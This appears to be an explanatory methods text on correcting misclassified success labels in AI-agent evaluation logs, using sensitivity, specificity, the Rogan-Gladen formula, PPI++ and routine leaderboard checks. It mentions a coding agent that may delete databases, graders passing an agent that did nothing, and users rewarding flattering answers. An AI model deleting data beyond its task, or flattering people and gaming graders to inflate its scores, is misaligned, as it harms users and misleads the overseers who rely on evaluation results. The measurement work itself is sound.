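| By the logged value | The share of recorded successes that are real, and the share of recorded failures that are real |
| By the true outcome | Sensitivity and specificity |
| At random, regardless of either | All four |

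Dong and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, which is half of the first design. HMIC's auditors started from reports of crime rather than crime records, so they could estimate sensitivity.

A random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter. Im therefore sampled by domain, type of safeguard and pattern of disagreement between the automatic methods, then weighted the sampled episodes to represent the full 2,160. This is efficient, but reusing the labels without the weights gives biased error rates. An analyst comparing two agents should also sample from each one separately, because a pooled sample hides differences in misclassification between them.

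The amount of checking needed depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may delete databases. To show that it sometimes does, an analyst needs only a few confirmed cases, so the search should miss as few deletions as possible, and a person can discard the false alarms. Estimating how often it happens also requires checking some episodes that the search did not flag.

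### Correct the recorded rate

With sensitivity and specificity in hand, the analyst can work back from the recorded success rate to the true one. Multiplying out the misclassification formula and collecting everything that contains p gives

p_obs = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp)

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

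p = (p_obs + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The recorded success rates of the two hypothetical agents were 53% for Agent A and 38% for Agent B. Specificity was 0.95 for both, and sensitivity was 0.85 for Agent A and 0.60 for Agent B.

Agent A: (0.53 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 60%

Agent B: (0.38 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 60%

The 15-point gap disappears. If the analyst had instead pooled the two validation samples and used the average sensitivity of 0.725 for both agents, the corrected rates would have been 71% and 49%, which would have widened the false gap from 15 points to 22.

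### How many episodes to check

The corrected rate is less certain than the recorded one, because the analyst has only estimated the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate behaves in large samples. If the validation sample is separate from the main data, the standard error is approximately

√[Var(p_obs) + p²·Var(Se) + (1 − p)²·Var(Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

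Suppose each of the two agents has 1,000 logged episodes and the analyst checks some additional ones, of which 60% are truly solved. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points. The last column is calculated without the log, using only the share of checked episodes that the agent truly solved.

| Episodes checked per agent | Agent A, corrected | Agent B, corrected | Checked episodes alone |
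|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 | ±21 | ±14 |
| 200 | ±7 | ±12 | ±7 |
| 500 | ±5 | ±8 | ±4 |

With 200 checks per agent, the corrected gap is zero with a margin of about 13 points, so one agent could still lead by ten points. Agent B's margins are wider because its field is less accurate. For B, the corrected estimate is always less precise than one from the checked episodes alone.

An analyst who has a random sample of the agent's own episodes can do better by combining the two sources. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++:

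p = true rate in checked episodes + λ × (recorded rate in the main data − recorded rate in checked episodes)

If the checked episodes contain a higher share of recorded successes than the main data, they were probably a lucky draw, and the second term lowers the estimate. The analyst chooses λ to make the margin as small as possible. With 200 checks, the margins would be about ±5 for Agent A and ±6 for Agent B. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the error rates come from another source, or when the analyst sampled by true outcome.

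In that second case, the length of the interval also depends on how the labels are divided between solved and unsolved tasks, and Lee and colleagues propose a way to divide them that shortens it. By the standard error formula, about three quarters of Agent B's checks should be on solved tasks, because its sensitivity is the larger source of uncertainty. However, the analyst often can't tell which tasks were solved without checking them.

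### When the formula breaks down

If sensitivity and specificity add up to one, the correction divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that no correction is possible in this case because the field is as likely to record a success for a failed task as for a solved one, so it contains no information about the true rate.

Being close to that point is nearly as bad. Im's figures imply that the first judge in the table had a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 8%, so the denominator is only 0.04. The formula then returns the human reviewers' success rate of 57%, but it would return 65% if specificity were one percentage point higher and 44% if it were one point lower. The reviewers found only 52 episodes in which the agent had mishandled the task, so changing one label could move specificity by about two points, and no realistic number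 of labels would make this judge's pass rate useful.

The formula can also produce impossible results. The corrected rate is negative if the recorded rate is below the estimated false positive rate, and above 100% if the recorded rate is above the estimated sensitivity. The audit of recommendation systems had only three labels for estimating specificity on one set of films, so the estimate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three of the four corrected rates for that set were negative.

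*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the problem more carefully. It uses a classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, so its false positive rate was 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the recorded share was below this rate. They also recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time with new values for both error rates and a new sample of papers, so the final interval includes the uncertainty from validation. For agents, the analyst should resample whole tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

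No correction helps if the field never varies. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for real customers, a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the recorded rate is zero and the judge does better than chance, the correction formula always gives zero or a negative number.

### Reusing error rates from another agent

Validating a field once and reusing the result saves time, because checking episodes is slow. But reuse is risky, especially when the result is the share of recorded successes that are real, because that share depends on how often the agent succeeds. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the share changes as follows.

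| True success rate | Recorded successes that are real | Recorded failures that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 81% |
| 30% | 88% | 94% |
| 10% | 65% | 98% |

Suppose a grader passes 85% of the tasks an agent solves and 5% of the tasks it fails. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks gets 53 recorded successes on average, of which 51 (96%) are real. An agent that solves 10 gets 13 on average, of which only 8.5 are real, because it has more failures that the grader can pass by mistake. A team that validated the field on the stronger agent might assume that 96% of the weaker agent's recorded successes were also real, and count 12.5 instead of 8.5.

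Sensitivity and specificity can differ between agents, even though they don't depend on the success rate in this way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three language models judged the code, with the benchmark's tests as the reference. The judges accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent, even on the same tasks. When Li corrected the newer version's success rate using the judges' error rates on the older version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

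Correcting a new version's metric with error rates borrowed from the old version can do harm. The correction removes the error that both versions share, but dividing by Se + Sp − 1 enlarges the part that differs. If Agent A were the old version and Agent B the new one, applying A's error rates to B would give 0.33 / 0.80, or 41%, and the false gap would grow from 15 points to 19.

Error rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Im tried a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 120 labelled episodes. Without the policy document, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and failed 11 of the 55 episodes that the human reviewers considered correct in every respect. With the document, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Even a small change to a judge's prompt is therefore a good reason to validate the judge again.

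Benchimol and colleagues ask researchers to say whether a validation study used a different population from their own and, if so, to discuss the implications. Li recommends checking the current outputs of both versions on the same tasks. The judge saves little of that work because, with 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the interval for the comparison by only 5%.

### Recompute the result under plausible error rates

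When there is no validation sample, or only one for a different agent, quantitative bias analysis shows how the result would change under a range of plausible error rates. Those rates have to come from outside the data, as *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* points out, because a recorded success rate of 38% is consistent with many combinations of sensitivity, specificity and true success rate.

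Suppose the analyst has validated the field for Agent A, whose true rate is 60%, but not for Agent B. If the field's specificity is also 0.95 for B, the estimate of B's true rate depends on the field's sensitivity for B.

| Assumed sensitivity for B | B's corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.65 | 55% |
| 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 66% |

Agent A is ahead unless B's sensitivity is below 0.60, so the analyst can look for evidence on whether it is. A sensitivity that low would be surprising if the grader reached nearly all of B's episodes, but quite plausible if it reached only half of them, as with HAL's Generalist scaffold. In the latter case, the analyst should not rank the two agents. When even a plausible range for sensitivity is hard to defend, the bounds from the graded fraction are safer.

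A probabilistic version replaces the list of scenarios with repeated random draws. Goldstein and colleagues use the validated records to estimate the probability that a patient with a given recorded code has the condition. They then simulate a true value for every patient in the main study, calculate the result, and repeat this many times with slightly different probabilities. The spread of the results shows how much errors in the codes affect the result. Because the method starts from the probability that a recorded value is real, it has the same weakness as the 96% figure above: probabilities estimated from a strong agent would give wrong answers for a weak one.

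The output is only as reliable as the assumed ranges. An analyst who assumes the same error rates for both agents rules out differential misclassification in advance, so the analysis will look reassuring whatever the log contains.

### What routine checks would have caught

Im's validation required two people to read 120 episodes. Liu proposes five checks, each needing only a few lines of code, that a leaderboard could publish with every score.

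| Check | Would have exposed | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Print the graded fraction | Generalist's missing grades | Wrong verdicts from a grader that did run, including the collapsed telecom scores |
| Add up cost over root spans and print the ratio to the all-span total | HAL's doubled costs | Providers' different definitions of input tokens |
| Tag every action with its author | The grader's actions in HAL's lists | Actions with the wrong tag |
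| Name the grader version and publish every verdict that a re-grade changes | The reordering of τ²-bench's banking and airline results | Faults that both versions share |
| Put a list of known errors inside the archive | Nothing new | Every undiscovered error |

The graded fraction is probably the most valuable, because a missing grade can change a score by any amount and the harness can easily record whether the grader ran. Reconstructing it afterwards is less reliable, as the error in Liu's first count showed. A high fraction does not mean the grades are accurate, though. The grader ran on every scripted test episode that ended with a stop marker, and it still passed the agent that did nothing.

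Liu calls it a "bug signature" when the all-span total is exactly twice the root-span total. Other ratios above one are also suspect. Adding up only root spans can undercount usage, giving a total of zero if a scaffold wraps a whole episode in one root span that has no usage record. Liu's alternative, counting each response identifier once, avoids this. Neither method would have caught the error in Zed, which counted cached tokens twice within a single call.

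A list of changed verdicts would have shown the collapse in telecom scores to anyone who read it. Naming the grader version alone would not have caught the error, because the label on the collapsed scores would have been correct. Liu also wants the re-grading command to stop when too many replayed tool calls return results that differ from the originals. This limit would have caught the error even if nobody read the list, because every call to a customer tool failed. A volunteer's separate proposal would report the number of mismatches and make such a limit optional.

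The list of known errors can't find anything. It only warns people who download the data after somebody has added it.

All five checks test whether software recorded what its developers intended. They would not show that a maintainer closed a pull request because someone else had already fixed the problem, that a turn was long because the tests were slow, or that a user clicked thumbs-up because the answer was flattering. Validating those fields requires checking a sample of cases, as Peralta and colleagues did with pull requests, or comparing the trend with an independent source, as ONS does with its crime survey.
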